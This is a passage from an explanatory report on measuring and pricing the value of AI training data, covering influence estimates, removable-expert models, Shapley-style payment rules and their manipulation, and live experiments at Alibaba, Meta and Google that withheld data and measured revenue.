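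*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) counts an example as influential if its update moved the model closer to its final parameters, which can be calculated from saved checkpoints of public models. The measure can't be read as a leave-one-out value, because a model trained without the example would have ended up with different final parameters. In the models studied, literature was more aligned with the movement toward the final parameters early in training, and science and technology were more aligned later. This is a reason for care with experiments that add a source only near the end of training.

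### Building models from removable parts

Developers can also plan for removals before training by having separate parts of a model learn from separate data. They can then leave out one part to simulate a model trained without that part's data.

Na and colleagues make a copy of a partly trained language model for each portion of the data and train each copy on its own portion. To estimate how a model trained on only some of the portions would perform, they average the parameters of the corresponding copies and test the result, with no further training. Averaging works because the copies share a starting point and haven't moved far from it.

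They compared the averaged models with models actually trained on the combined data, scoring both by perplexity, a version of prediction loss. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.95 to 0.99 on text from outside the training collections and 0.77 to 0.95 on held-out text from the training sources. On the held-out text, the average of the copies' separate scores, each on text like its own portion, predicted the results better. Averaged models with 130 million parameters also predicted how real models with 1.1 billion would score on outside text, with a correlation of 0.93. In one experiment with pairs of academic fields, testing all 231 pairs would take 640 GPU-hours with averaging and 2,688 with ordinary training.

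Na and colleagues didn't test leave-one-out comparisons, in which the full collection has one more source than the collection it is compared with. In each of their experiments, every combination had the same number of sources. Their results better support using the method when another source replaces the removed one, or when the goal is to find which source's removal would harm the model most, because the combinations being compared are then the same size. Even so, they mostly tested combinations of two or three portions, not of everything but one. The method also can't estimate the effect of removing data that the shared starting model was trained on, which in their experiments was Wikipedia and a collection of old books.

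In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) keep several image generators separate and average their outputs. Suppose there are six artists and four models, A, B, C and D. Four models form six different pairs, so each artist's pictures can be used to train a different pair. To remove the artist whose work was used to train A and B, one uses only C and D. Every other artist's work was used to train C, D or both. The number of combinations grows so fast that 22 models are enough for more than 700,000 artists, while retraining would need a separate model for each artist.

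This method only works for one artist at a time, so it can't simulate a data strike. In the example, removing a second artist whose pictures went to C and D would leave no models. Removing even one artist also halves the number of models and changes how much weight the others' pictures get, which can alter the output for reasons unrelated to the missing work.

Dai and Gifford checked their method against 385 retrained models, one trained on all 384 small pictures in a set and the others each trained with a different picture left out. For 1,024 generated images, they listed the eight training pictures that looked most similar and the eight whose removal changed the image most. The two lists shared at least one picture for 272 images using their method and 283 using retraining, compared with 159 expected by chance. The two methods behave alike on average, but this doesn't establish that they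 identify the same pictures.

In larger training sets, removing any one source made less difference. Of 3,731 images from a model of black-and-white handwritten digits, 14 stayed exactly the same no matter which single source Dai and Gifford removed. They suggest that such images may fall outside existing copyright standards because no particular source was needed to make them. A group of sources could still have been necessary, but their method can't test that.

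FlexOlmo applies the idea to a language model with a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of the model's sub-networks, called experts. Shi and colleagues first trained a shared model on public web text, then trained one expert on each of seven other datasets, such as news, Reddit and code, without changing the shared parts. Users of the finished model can switch off any expert.

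With all seven experts, the model averaged 52.4 across a broad set of tests, against 42.4 for the public model alone. When Shi and colleagues switched off the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks. No other expert had trained on the news dataset, so the remaining model is essentially the one they would have built without it. We can't infer from this how much an ordinary model would lose, because in ordinary training all the data affects all the parameters, and Shi and colleagues didn't train an ordinary model without the news for comparison.

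The design can also lower performance. In a smaller version with three added datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of compute and 51.5 with twice as much. A developer with plenty of compute would give up several points to keep the option of removing data later.

That option may be harder to provide for users' chats. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that keeping all the shared parts fixed, as FlexOlmo does, works for pretraining but not for post-training, where developers mostly use conversations. If the shared parts are also trained on the chats, some of the chats' influence remains after an expert is switched off. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off for merged models. After an expert was removed, the model scored better if it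 kept shared parameters averaged over all the experts, including the removed one.

A developer can't reliably estimate the effect of removing data by switching off experts in an existing mixture-of-experts model. Ordinary models of this kind perform much worse when restricted to some of their experts, even on a narrow range of tasks, according to *EMO* (2026). Their training doesn't assign each expert its own data source, so the drop in quality after removing an expert is a poor measure of the value of any particular data.

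### Choosing a method

For a large withdrawal, such as a tenth of all users or a whole industry's articles, proxy models are usually the best choice because they are trained without the data and so account for overlap between sources. Gradients are better suited to searching millions of examples for the few that most influenced a particular answer. With either method, researchers should check some of their estimates by retraining the model without the data in question. The sets they remove for these checks should be similar in size and content to the withdrawal they are studying.

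| Method | Cost | Measured agreement with retraining | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy models at usual learning rates | At least two small runs; about 2% of a full run each in Magnusson and colleagues' test | About 80% of pairs; rank correlation below 0.75 with tuned models | Removing large groups or whole sources |
| Proxy models at low learning rates | The same | Rank correlation above 0.92 | Ranking sources by importance |
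| Random subsets and regression | Many runs, which then serve for every source | Almost perfect for small image models | Overlapping sources, with models that are quick to train |
| Influence functions on simple classifiers | One trained model | Rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99, but sizes usually too small | Ranking groups of examples |
| TRAK | Gradients for every example, from a few models | About 0.2 on photographs | Searching large datasets for influential examples |
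| MAGIC | Three to five training runs for each number measured | 0.96 to 0.97 for a random 1%; lower for 20% | Small removals, especially from fine-tuning data |
| Averaging separately trained copies | One short run per portion of data | 0.95 to 0.99 on outside text | Comparing combinations with equal numbers of sources |
| Dai and Gifford's ensembles | About 20 models for hundreds of thousands of sources | Similar overall pattern; no direct score | Removing one source at a time |
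| FlexOlmo | One expert per dataset, planned before training | Nearly exact for the modular model; untested for ordinary ones | Datasets whose owners may withdraw them |

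## Dividing the value among contributors

After the value of a body of data is estimated, the contributors still have to divide the money. Paying each of them their own leave-one-out value can leave everyone with nothing or cost the buyer twice what the data is worth.

### Why the separate losses don't add up

Suppose a model scores 50 with neither of two sources and 80 with both. The sources could be two copies of the same newspaper archive, or they could be a set of photographs and their captions, neither of which is useful alone.

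| | Two copies of an archive | Photographs and captions |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither source | 50 | 50 |
| Score with one source | 80 | 50 |
| Score with both sources | 80 | 80 |
| Leave-one-out value of each | 0 | 30 |
| Sum of leave-one-out values | 0 | 60 |
| Gain from both together | 30 | 30 |
| Shapley value of each | 15 | 15 |

A buyer who paid $1 per point of leave-one-out value would get the archives free and pay $60 for the photographs and captions, which together add only 30 points. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) describes the same pattern in data markets, where leave-one-out payments are lower than Shapley payments when sellers have similar data and higher when their data is useful only in combination.

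### Averaging over every order of joining

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of any joint effort. It gives each contributor the average of what they add across every possible order of joining. If the two sources are copies of the same archive, the first to join adds 30 points and the second adds none. If they are the photographs and their captions, the first adds nothing and the second adds 30. Each source comes first in half of the orders, so its average is 15 points in both cases.

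For *n* contributors, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[\,U(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - U(P_i^{\pi})\,\right]$$

Here *π* is one of the *n*! possible orders, *P<sub>i</sub><sup>π</sup>* is the set of contributors who come before contributor *i* in that order, and *U* is the quality score. No other rule meets all four of these conditions:

- A contributor who never changes the score, whoever else has joined, gets nothing.
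- Two contributors who would add the same amount to every possible group get the same value.
- If the score is a sum of smaller scores, such as one for each test question, a contributor's value is the sum of their values on the smaller scores.
- The values add up to the whole gain over the floor.

In the previous section's invented example, the model scored 20 without news, forum posts or textbooks and 54 with all three.

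| Order of joining | News adds | Forum posts add | Textbooks add |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, forum posts, textbooks | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| News, textbooks, forum posts | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Forum posts, news, textbooks | 6 | 18 | 10 |
| Forum posts, textbooks, news | 6 | 18 | 10 |
| Textbooks, news, forum posts | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Textbooks, forum posts, news | 6 | 18 | 10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **13** | **11** | **10** |

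The averages add up to 34, the full gain. The leave-one-out values are 6, 4 and 10, which would leave 14 of the 34 points unassigned.

### Data Shapley

In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied the Shapley value to training data and called the result Data Shapley. A contributor can be a single example, a person or an institution, and the score divided among contributors is the model's performance on held-out data.

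An exact calculation needs a trained model for every possible subset. Si and Pei (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions*, note that the problem is #P-hard, so nobody expects to find a fast exact method that works in general. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values from a sample of orders:

1. Put the contributors in a random order.
2. Add their data one contributor at a time, retrain the model each time, and record how much the score changes.
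3. Stop once the score is within a small tolerance of the full-data score, and count everyone still waiting as adding zero.
4. Repeat with new random orders until each contributor's average settles.

Stopping early saves a lot of training because later contributors usually add little to the score. The tolerance is based on how much the score would vary with a different sample of test examples.

In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou used the records of 1,000 patients from UK Biobank, a medical research database, to train a simple model to predict breast cancer, then estimated each patient's value to the model. Its predictions got worse when they removed the most valuable patients first and improved when they removed the least valuable first. Trained on all 1,000 patients, the model was right 68.7 percent of the time. If guessing is right 50 percent of the time, the average patient added about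 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of what one answer counts for on the 1,000-patient test. Values that small can be estimated only by averaging over many orders of adding patients to the training data.

Data Shapley has been most convincing as a way to find bad data. Ghorbani and Zou trained a skin lesion classifier on 1,155 pictures from a Google image search, and its accuracy on expert photographs was 29.6 percent. After they dropped the pictures with negative Shapley values and gave more weight to the most valuable ones, accuracy rose to 37.8 percent.

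Negative values are awkward if contributors expect payment. When Ghorbani and Zou valued data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, the value of Nottingham's data was clearly negative. They suspect this was because Nottingham's diagnosed patients were not noticeably older than its healthy ones, whereas in the population as a whole they are. Nottingham's records may still have been accurate, and a model for its own patients might have needed them. Ghorbani and Zou don't propose paying people exactly what the formula gives.

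### Values from a single training run

To avoid all this retraining, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, calculate values while a language model trains. Training proceeds in small steps, each using a batch of examples, and they estimate how much each example in the batch lowered the loss on a chosen set of validation text. For a small enough step, this is

$$\eta\; g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_i$$

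where *η* is the learning rate and *g*<sub>val</sub> and *g<sub>i</sub>* are the gradients of the loss on the validation text and on example *i*. An example's value is the sum of these amounts over the whole run. In this approximation the examples' effects simply add, so what an example contributes to a step is also its Shapley value for that step. A second version includes a correction for interactions, which lowers the value of examples that resemble others in the same batch.

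The researchers tested both versions on GPT-2 small, trained on the parts of the Pile without copyrighted text. The simple version took hardly longer than ordinary training, and the second took about twice as long. The second version gave about 16 percent of the pieces of text negative values. Retraining without those pieces reached the same test loss in about 25 percent fewer steps.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 write texts on the same topic as a Wikipedia passage about musicians joining a band, including a story about a violinist who discovers jazz. Among some 320,000 pieces of training text, the passage ranked about 142nd on average by its value for predicting these texts, but only about 20,900th by the words it shared with them. The researchers conclude that rights holders deserve payment even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The ranking suggests that influence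 extends beyond copying, but a passage can rank high and still have a tiny value, and the model may have had many other passages about musicians to learn from.

The faster method no longer compares models trained on different data. At each step, it starts from the parameters produced by all the data so far and estimates what that step would have done with fewer examples. A model that had never seen those examples would have reached the step with different parameters. The values therefore divide up the progress of one training run, and don't measure how much performance would be lost by retraining without a contributor's work.

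The developer has to either choose the validation text before training starts or save intermediate copies of the model and approximate the values later. The fast calculation works for a basic training procedure but not for Adam, a more popular one, so the researchers use the basic procedure as a stand-in.

### A value for one purpose, in one company

A common objection is that the values depend on the chosen score. Zou agrees, saying in Stanford HAI's *Quantifying the Value of Data* (2021) that a Data Shapley value isn't an intrinsic property of the data. He gives the example of blood sugar readings, which are worth more than blood pressure for predicting diabetes but perhaps less for predicting heart disease. Leave-one-out values have the same limitation. A contract can name the score in advance, but whoever chooses it largely decides who gets paid.

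The values also depend on who else contributes. If a third newspaper offers the same archive, each copy's value falls from 15 to 10, even though the first two owners have changed nothing. This seems reasonable for a price, since abundant goods are usually cheap, but it makes the owners' income unpredictable. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) studies how one owner's value changes as more owners join.

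A more serious problem for anyone planning a withdrawal is that Shapley values don't determine what happens when a group leaves. The archives and the photographs have the same value of 15, but losing one source removes nothing in the first case and everything in the second. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, give an example with three contributors and a test on three topics. In one version, each contributor covers a different topic. In the other, the first two contributors both cover topics one and two, and the third covers topic three. Every contributor's Shapley value is 1/3 in both versions, but if the second and third contributors leave, the score falls from 1 to 1/3 in the first version and only to 2/3 in the second.

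Without some assumption about how a model's score depends on its training data, comparing two datasets by their Shapley values can provably be no better than guessing. The values work well when the data is a mixture of good and bad examples and every good example is at least as useful as every bad one, whatever else is in the training set. This probably explains why Shapley values are better at finding mislabelled pictures than at predicting the effect of a data strike.

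### Noise, and the Banzhaf value

Training the same model twice can produce almost unrelated rankings of the contributors. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, calculated the values of individual pictures in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out values and 0.038 for Shapley values.

Averaging over more runs reduces the noise but multiplies the computation. The single-run method avoids this problem by valuing only the run that took place, though a contributor might still object if they would have been paid twice as much under another random seed. Wang and Jia instead recommend the Banzhaf value, which averages what a contributor adds to every possible group of the others, counting each group equally. They prove that, within a family of rules that includes the Shapley and leave-one-out values, the Banzhaf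 value tolerates the most noise before the ranking of two contributors reverses. However, Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the total gain, which is a drawback when dividing money.

Noise is less of a problem when valuing large contributions, because removing a publisher's million articles changes the score far more than removing one picture. The best reply to the objection about noise is therefore to value whole collections, though this doesn't help individuals unless they pool their work.

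### Copies and false names

Contributors who know the formula can exploit it. If one of the two archive owners registers a second copy under a false name, each of the three identical sources is worth 10 points, and that owner collects 20 instead of 15. The owner of the photographs can do the same without copying anything, by registering two halves of the collection under separate names. If the model needs both halves as well as the captions, each of the three sources is again worth 10, and the owner of the photographs collects 20.

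*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tested copying with two parties who supplied pictures of handwritten digits. As one party registered more copies of its data, its combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell. Replacing accuracy with a score designed to ignore copies removed the gain.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, prove that no payment rule can give every registered name its exact Shapley value and also prevent contributors from gaining by using several names. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) recommends the Banzhaf value or a version of the Shapley value with reduced weights. In the archive example, the Banzhaf value of each source falls from 15 to 7.5 when the cheat adds a copy, so the cheat still collects 15 in total,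 but the honest owner loses half of their payment. If the buyer scales up the payments to spend the full 30, the cheat again collects 20.

Burnat and Davidson propose grouping copies and near-copies, then treating each group as one contributor. In their tests on artificial data, cheaters received 1.74 times their honest share under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times that share after grouping. Grouping by similarity can't detect someone who splits a collection into parts with nothing in common. Detecting that would require identity checks or ownership records.

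*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of companies splitting their data among subsidiaries. The method values every item separately and pays each owner the sum of their items' values, so nobody's payment depends on how the other owners organise themselves. Copying remains a problem because a copied item still counts as a new one.

### The core

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies the four conditions, but people can still object to the result, even though Zou says in the Stanford article that "there's only one way to split the bonus where everyone is happy". Suppose one person owns the captions and two others each own a full copy of the photographs. The captions and one copy together add 30 points, but neither adds anything alone, and the second copy adds nothing more.

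| Rule | Captions | Each copy of the photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Shapley | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| Banzhaf | 22.5 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| Core | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Under the Shapley value, the caption owner and one photograph owner get 25 between them, though they could produce the full 30 without the other photograph owner, so they have a reason to complain and to leave. The core is the set of divisions in which no group gets less than it could produce by itself. The only such division here gives the caption owner all 30 and the photograph owners nothing, because the caption owner can always use the other's photograph instead.

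Often no division gives every group of contributors at least as much as it could produce alone. For example, each of the two owners of the same newspaper archive could produce 30 points alone, but there are only 30 to share. In such cases researchers use the least core, which minimizes the largest gap between what any group could produce alone and what it receives. Here it gives each owner 15 points.

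Experiments haven't settled which rule best identifies the most important data. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) removed the highest-ranked data in blocks of 5 percent and retrained. The least core was better at picking out important data on some datasets, while the Shapley value was better on data from Chatbot Arena. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) reports that a new variant of the least core beat both the Shapley value and an older variant in nearly all of its removal tests. These tests are useful for choosing data, but they can't show which division is fair. That depends on whether shares should reflect what groups could get by walking away, as in the core, or what people add on average, as in the Shapley value.

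### Is one creator's work worth anything?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told The Verge that individual creators and publishers "tend to overestimate the value of their specific content" for training AI. He suggested that Meta might do without the work of anyone who objected.

For individuals, the evidence mostly supports him. Meta's expert estimated the effect of a single book at less than 0.06 percent, and Lin and colleagues could discard half of their training pictures without changing the prediction they were studying. Shapley values don't make the average share any larger, because they have to add up to the total. If a developer set aside $100 million a year for ten million contributors, the average payment would be $10 a year.

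In a reply to Zuckerberg on the Data Leverage newsletter, Vincent accepts that a payment based on any one person's measured contribution would probably be small. He warns that a poor method of dividing the money could increase inequality if most people got 50 cents and a few got a windfall. But he objects that Zuckerberg assumes creators will never coordinate. If everyone refused to let their content be used, Vincent argues, training would more or less stop. Wages in many occupations depend on collective bargaining as well as individual merit, and he sees no reason why deals over content should be different.

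The photograph example supports his point. Separately, each photograph owner has a leave-one-out value of zero and gets nothing in the core. If the two form a union, the caption owner can't make them compete. Their joint leave-one-out value is 30, and their joint Shapley value rises from 10 to 15. A company therefore takes a risk if it refuses to deal with a contributor because their individual value is zero, since its other contributors might refuse as well.

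But the argument works only if the union controls nearly all of the substitutes. If a third person with the same photographs stays outside, the union's leave-one-out value is zero again. This is hard to achieve with ordinary web text, since even removing 1,158 news publishers made little measurable difference in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. Each member also knows that leaving would barely weaken the union, and a company could lure them away with a small payment.

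Forming a union can reduce its members' Shapley values. If two of three owners of the same archive register as one contributor, their combined value falls from 20 to 15. They would do better to bargain together over the total payment but register separately when it is divided.

### Royalties based on measured contribution

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose paying copyright owners a "Shapley Royalty Share" of what users pay for a picture or text. The score measures how much more likely a model is to produce that particular output after training on a group of owners' works than after training on none of them:

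$$U(S) = \log\frac{p_S(x)}{p_{\varnothing}(x)}$$

Here *x* is the output, and *p<sub>S</sub>* and *p*<sub>∅</sub> are the probabilities the two models assign to it. Each owner's royalty is their Shapley value divided by the sum of everyone's, with negative values counted as zero.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned an image generator on every combination of works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The largest share of the royalty went to the artist whose style a picture most resembled, and when a picture mixed styles, the artists involved shared the royalty. The researchers did the same with a small language model and five collections of text. For a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, and a collection of European Parliament proceedings had a negative value.

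The results are less reassuring when no owner contributed much. In one test, the researchers asked for a Coca-Cola logo from a model whose four copyright owners were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google. The method split the royalty almost equally among them. Wang and colleagues regard this as a sensible outcome, but a user's payment would go to four companies whose logos had little to do with the picture. Because the method divides each owner's contribution by the total contribution, it always pays out the whole royalty, however small that total is. A better scheme would pay less into the pool when the copyrighted works made little difference.

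The proposal suits a handful of large owners, because each combination of owners needs its own trained model. Shares for small owners would be tiny and noisy, and an owner could still gain by registering copies. A developer could reduce the computation by valuing a sample of outputs and applying the average shares to all its revenue. An earlier proposal for AI-generated music estimates contributions with TRAK instead of retraining.

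The developer also needs a share, and Wang and colleagues suggest treating it as one more contributor, without whom nothing has any value. The developer's share is then larger when the data is more replaceable. Suppose there are two data owners. If their data is useful only in combination, the developer gets a third of the money, the same as each owner. If their contributions simply add up, it gets half. If their data is identical, the developer takes the place of the caption owner in the table above and gets two-thirds.

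*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) proposes paying for works that a model uses while answering, such as web pages it finds in a search. This avoids retraining, because the developer can run the same question again with only some of the pages and see whether the answer is still good enough. The paper divides the credit using the least core, and its method found good approximations with about a tenth as many language model calls as other methods needed. If several pages each contain the whole answer, none is indispensable and no division satisfies everyone, which must be common with news. The scheme also pays nothing for what the model learned from a creator's work in training.

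Contributors will want to know why somebody else got more, whichever formula a scheme uses. Si and Pei look for the smallest set of records that would reverse two owners' ranking if it moved from one owner to the other. If the set is small, a few exceptional records explain the difference, and an owner can check those more easily than an average over millions of orderings. A general "data dividend" would be much harder to audit because, as Stanford HAI points out, somebody would have to track each person's contribution across many tasks, platforms and companies.

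## Live experiments that withhold data and measure money

A two-point drop in a model's quality score might cost a company millions or nothing, depending on how users respond to the worse service and how much their response affects the company's income.

One way to convert a score into money is to put a price on each point. Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2019), in *Zorro*, do this for the data that advertisers buy about web users. They define the value of one person's data to one advertiser as

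$$V = \left|\,c - \bar{c}\,\right|$$

Here *c* is the chance that this person clicks on the advertisement, and *c̄* is the average chance across all people. If 1 percent of people click on a shoe advertisement but one person's browsing history puts their chance at 3 percent, the data adds 2 percentage points of accuracy. Multiplying this by what the advertiser would pay for each point gives the data's value in dollars.

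Using records of past clicks, Agarwal and colleagues found that user data improved this kind of accuracy by 30 to 69 percent, depending on the type of advertiser. From this they estimate that advertisers would lose at least $16 billion if the data disappeared. That is 30 percent of the $54 billion spent on such advertising in 2018, so they seem to assume that value falls in proportion to accuracy, which can't be tested with past clicks.

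A live experiment can measure how withholding data affects revenue. The company picks some users at random, withholds data from the service they receive, and compares revenue from them with revenue from everyone else. But most of these experiments withhold data only at prediction time, so they don't measure the revenue that would be lost if the model were retrained without the data.

### Alibaba's homepage without personal data

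The largest effect comes from *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Sun, Yuan and colleagues. On one day in the summer of 2019, they split 555,800 customers of an Alibaba-owned Chinese shopping platform into two groups. Both saw homepage recommendations from the same algorithm, but for one group it couldn't use customers' demographics or their past browsing, clicks and purchases, so it recommended whatever was popular.

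The number of different products on the homepage fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 filled 90 percent of the places, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun works. The share of recommended products that customers clicked on fell by 75 percent, and homepage sales by 81 percent.

It would be easy to conclude that personal data accounts for four-fifths of Alibaba's sales. But customers who don't find what they want on the homepage can type it into the search bar. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, report what the same customers did there. The last column of this table adds the two channels together:

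| Average per customer on the day | Homepage | Search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales with personal data (paper's units) | 1.363 | 9.109 | 10.472 |
| Change without it | −1.106 | +0.584 | −0.522 |
| Change in percent | −81% | +6% | −5% |
| Orders with personal data | 0.022 | 0.106 | 0.128 |
| Change in percent | −86% | +7% | −9% |

Extra purchases through search made up for about half of the lost homepage sales. Search was also a much bigger channel than the homepage, so total sales fell by only 5 percent. If the errors in the two channels are independent, the 95 percent interval for total sales runs from a loss of 11 percent to a gain of 1 percent. The number of orders varies less than sales, and it clearly fell, by 7 to 11 percent.

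The search engine kept its personal data throughout, so removing the data from the whole platform would probably have cost more than 5 percent. The popularity counts that replaced personal data also came from customers' behaviour, so the test measured the value of knowing who each customer is when the company still knew what customers in general were buying.

Homepage sales fell by 90 percent for small sellers and 79 percent for leading sellers. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a USC Marshall news article about the study, overstates the difference by reporting that the restriction had no significant impact on large merchants. Among customers, the drop was biggest for women, newer users and people in smaller cities and towns.

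### Meta's advertisements without purchases on other websites

Online shops often put a small piece of code, called a pixel, on their websites to tell Meta who has bought something. Meta trains a model on these purchases and uses it to show the shop's advertisements to people who are likely to buy. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the advertisements are instead shown to people who are likely to click, since Meta can observe clicks on its own platforms.

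For one week in autumn 2021, the researchers took 5 percent of the audience and budget of each of 70,909 campaigns and aimed the advertisements at people likely to buy. With another 5 percent, they aimed the advertisements at people likely to click. In both groups, they withheld the advertisements from a random tenth of people. By comparing purchases with and without the advertisements, they could count only the customers won by the advertising and exclude people who would have bought anyway.

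The last column here is calculated from the other two:

| | Customers won per $1,000 | Fewer when aiming at clicks | Rise in cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, all campaigns | 26.2 | 6.2 | 31% |
| Median, small advertisers | 80.9 | 17.6 | 28% |
| Median, large advertisers | 13.5 | 3.8 | 39% |
| Mean, all campaigns | 105.9 | 7.5 | 8% |

The headline result is a 31 percent rise in the cost of each extra customer, from $38.16 to $49.93. This figure applies the median loss to the median campaign. Using means instead gives 8 percent, because a few campaigns appear to win huge numbers of customers for very little money. Wernerfelt and colleagues suspect that many of those are errors, such as badly installed pixels, so they prefer the median. The median is probably the better guide to a typical campaign, but neither figure is an average weighted by spending, which a total for all advertisers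 would need.

Wernerfelt and colleagues also conclude that losing the data hurts small advertisers more than large ones. Small advertisers do lose more customers per $1,000, but large advertisers lose more in percentage terms. They acknowledge this and argue that the absolute numbers are easier to compare.

This experiment comes closer to an ablation than Alibaba's, because purchases are what the model learns to predict. It still left a lot of outside data in place, because Meta's models have many other inputs, some of which come from pixels, and removing them all wasn't feasible. The researchers therefore describe their estimate as arguably a lower bound on the value of all pixel data. A small error pushes the estimate up, because the model they used to predict clicks was slightly worse than Meta's usual one.

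This experiment measures costs to advertisers. Their budgets were fixed, so it can't show how much revenue Meta would lose if higher costs led them to spend less. It also covers only advertising, but Meta has since begun using data from other businesses to personalise feeds and AI responses, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds*.

### Google without European news publishers

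In the European Union, news publishers have a right to payment when online services use more than very short extracts of their work. Google has agreements with more than 4,400 publications and has been arguing with publishers and regulators about how much news content is worth. *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (Liu, 2025), written by a director of economics at Google, describes the company's attempt to measure that value.

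From November 14, 2024 to January 31, 2025, Google hid results from 13,409 news domains from 1 percent of users in Italy, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Denmark and Croatia. Another 1 percent served as the control group. The results below are for the last four weeks of the experiment, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. Discover is Google's feed of suggested articles.

| | Daily users | Advertising revenue |
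|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.77% (−0.97 to −0.58) | +0.02% (−0.48 to +0.52) |
| Discover | −5.47% (−5.77 to −5.16) | −2.03% (−3.16 to −0.91) |
| Google News | +1.54% (−0.55 to +3.62) | Carries no advertising |
| All Google services | – | −0.03% (−0.49 to +0.43) |

Google Search lost users but no measurable revenue. Liu's explanation, which seems right, is that people stopped coming for news but kept coming to shop, and Google earns its money from the shopping. The number of users fell by 0.77 percent, and an equal fall in revenue would have been outside the interval, so assuming a fixed price per user would have overstated the loss.

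Liu overstates the test's sensitivity in claiming that it would have detected an effect as small as 0.5 percent. A true loss of that size would have reached statistical significance only about half the time. The interval is consistent with a loss of up to €4.8 million for every €1 billion of search revenue, which would be a small loss for each publication when spread over thousands of them.

Discover's users were still leaving when the test ended, and a curve fitted to the data suggested that the loss would level off at 7.3 percent. Discover's revenue fell by about 9 percent in Belgium and 10 percent in Denmark, although it is a very small part of Google's business. The estimates may be somewhat diluted because Google recognised logged-out users by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, and treated anyone who deleted it as a new user. Among users whose cookies or accounts were older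 than the experiment, daily search users fell by 0.97 percent.

Google also hid only some news sites, those of publications based in the European Economic Area. YouTube, Facebook and Infobae, an Argentine news site that Spanish readers can easily use, were among the sites that gained the most clicks. Other sources filled part of the gap, as they did in the pretraining experiments with blocked newspapers.

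### Google without Wikipedia

Researchers outside Google had run a similar experiment years earlier. For *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017) persuaded 22 people, mostly students, to install a browser extension for two to three weeks. In randomly chosen search sessions, the extension secretly removed Wikipedia's links from Google's results. No participant worked out what it was doing.

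People clicked on a result after 26.1 percent of searches when Wikipedia links were visible and 14.0 percent when the extension had removed them. The difference is statistically significant if every search is treated as independent, but only marginally so (*p* = 0.065) after allowing for differences between participants. The second calculation is safer because the experiment had only 22 participants.

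Google's own test suggests a much smaller loss, since removing Wikipedia lowered the score by half a point out of 100. But the two results measure different things. McMahon and colleagues looked only at searches that would have shown a Wikipedia link, and the extension left a gap where Google would have moved another page up. They call their result a lower bound because Google could still use Wikipedia internally, for example to help rank other pages.

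Clicks are also a poor measure of revenue. In a second experiment with 224 online workers, the researchers removed the boxes in which Google displays facts from Wikipedia. The share of searches that led to a Wikipedia visit rose from 11.1 to 20.5 percent, because people had to click to get their answer. Fewer clicks can therefore mean a better results page. A click on Wikipedia also earns Google nothing directly, so losing those clicks could leave its revenue unchanged, as happened with news.

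### Other evidence on personalisation and tracking

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a test that switched off personalisation for some users of a social media platform, which the paper calls TipTop. These users logged in less often in the first month and were more likely to leave altogether. The paper roughly estimates, from time spent on the app, that doing this to everyone would cost TipTop about 4 million rupees (about $50,000) in advertising revenue in that month. The same users also saw less toxic content, a benefit not included in the revenue figure.

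*A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) lists several published estimates of larger losses from changes in privacy rules. Apple's requirement that apps ask permission before tracking people reduced affected firms' revenue by 8 to 40 percent. Safari's seven-day limit on cookies eliminated 13.1 percent of the gain from personalisation, not of revenue. People who opted out of targeted advertising brought in 52 percent less revenue than people who allowed it.

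The last figure doesn't come from random assignment, and people who opt out may differ from people who don't. It also depends on other people staying in, because advertisers will pay less for users they don't know about when they can choose users they do. If everyone opted out, advertisers wouldn't have that choice, and the price might fall by much less than 52 percent.

### From the company's revenue to the value of the data

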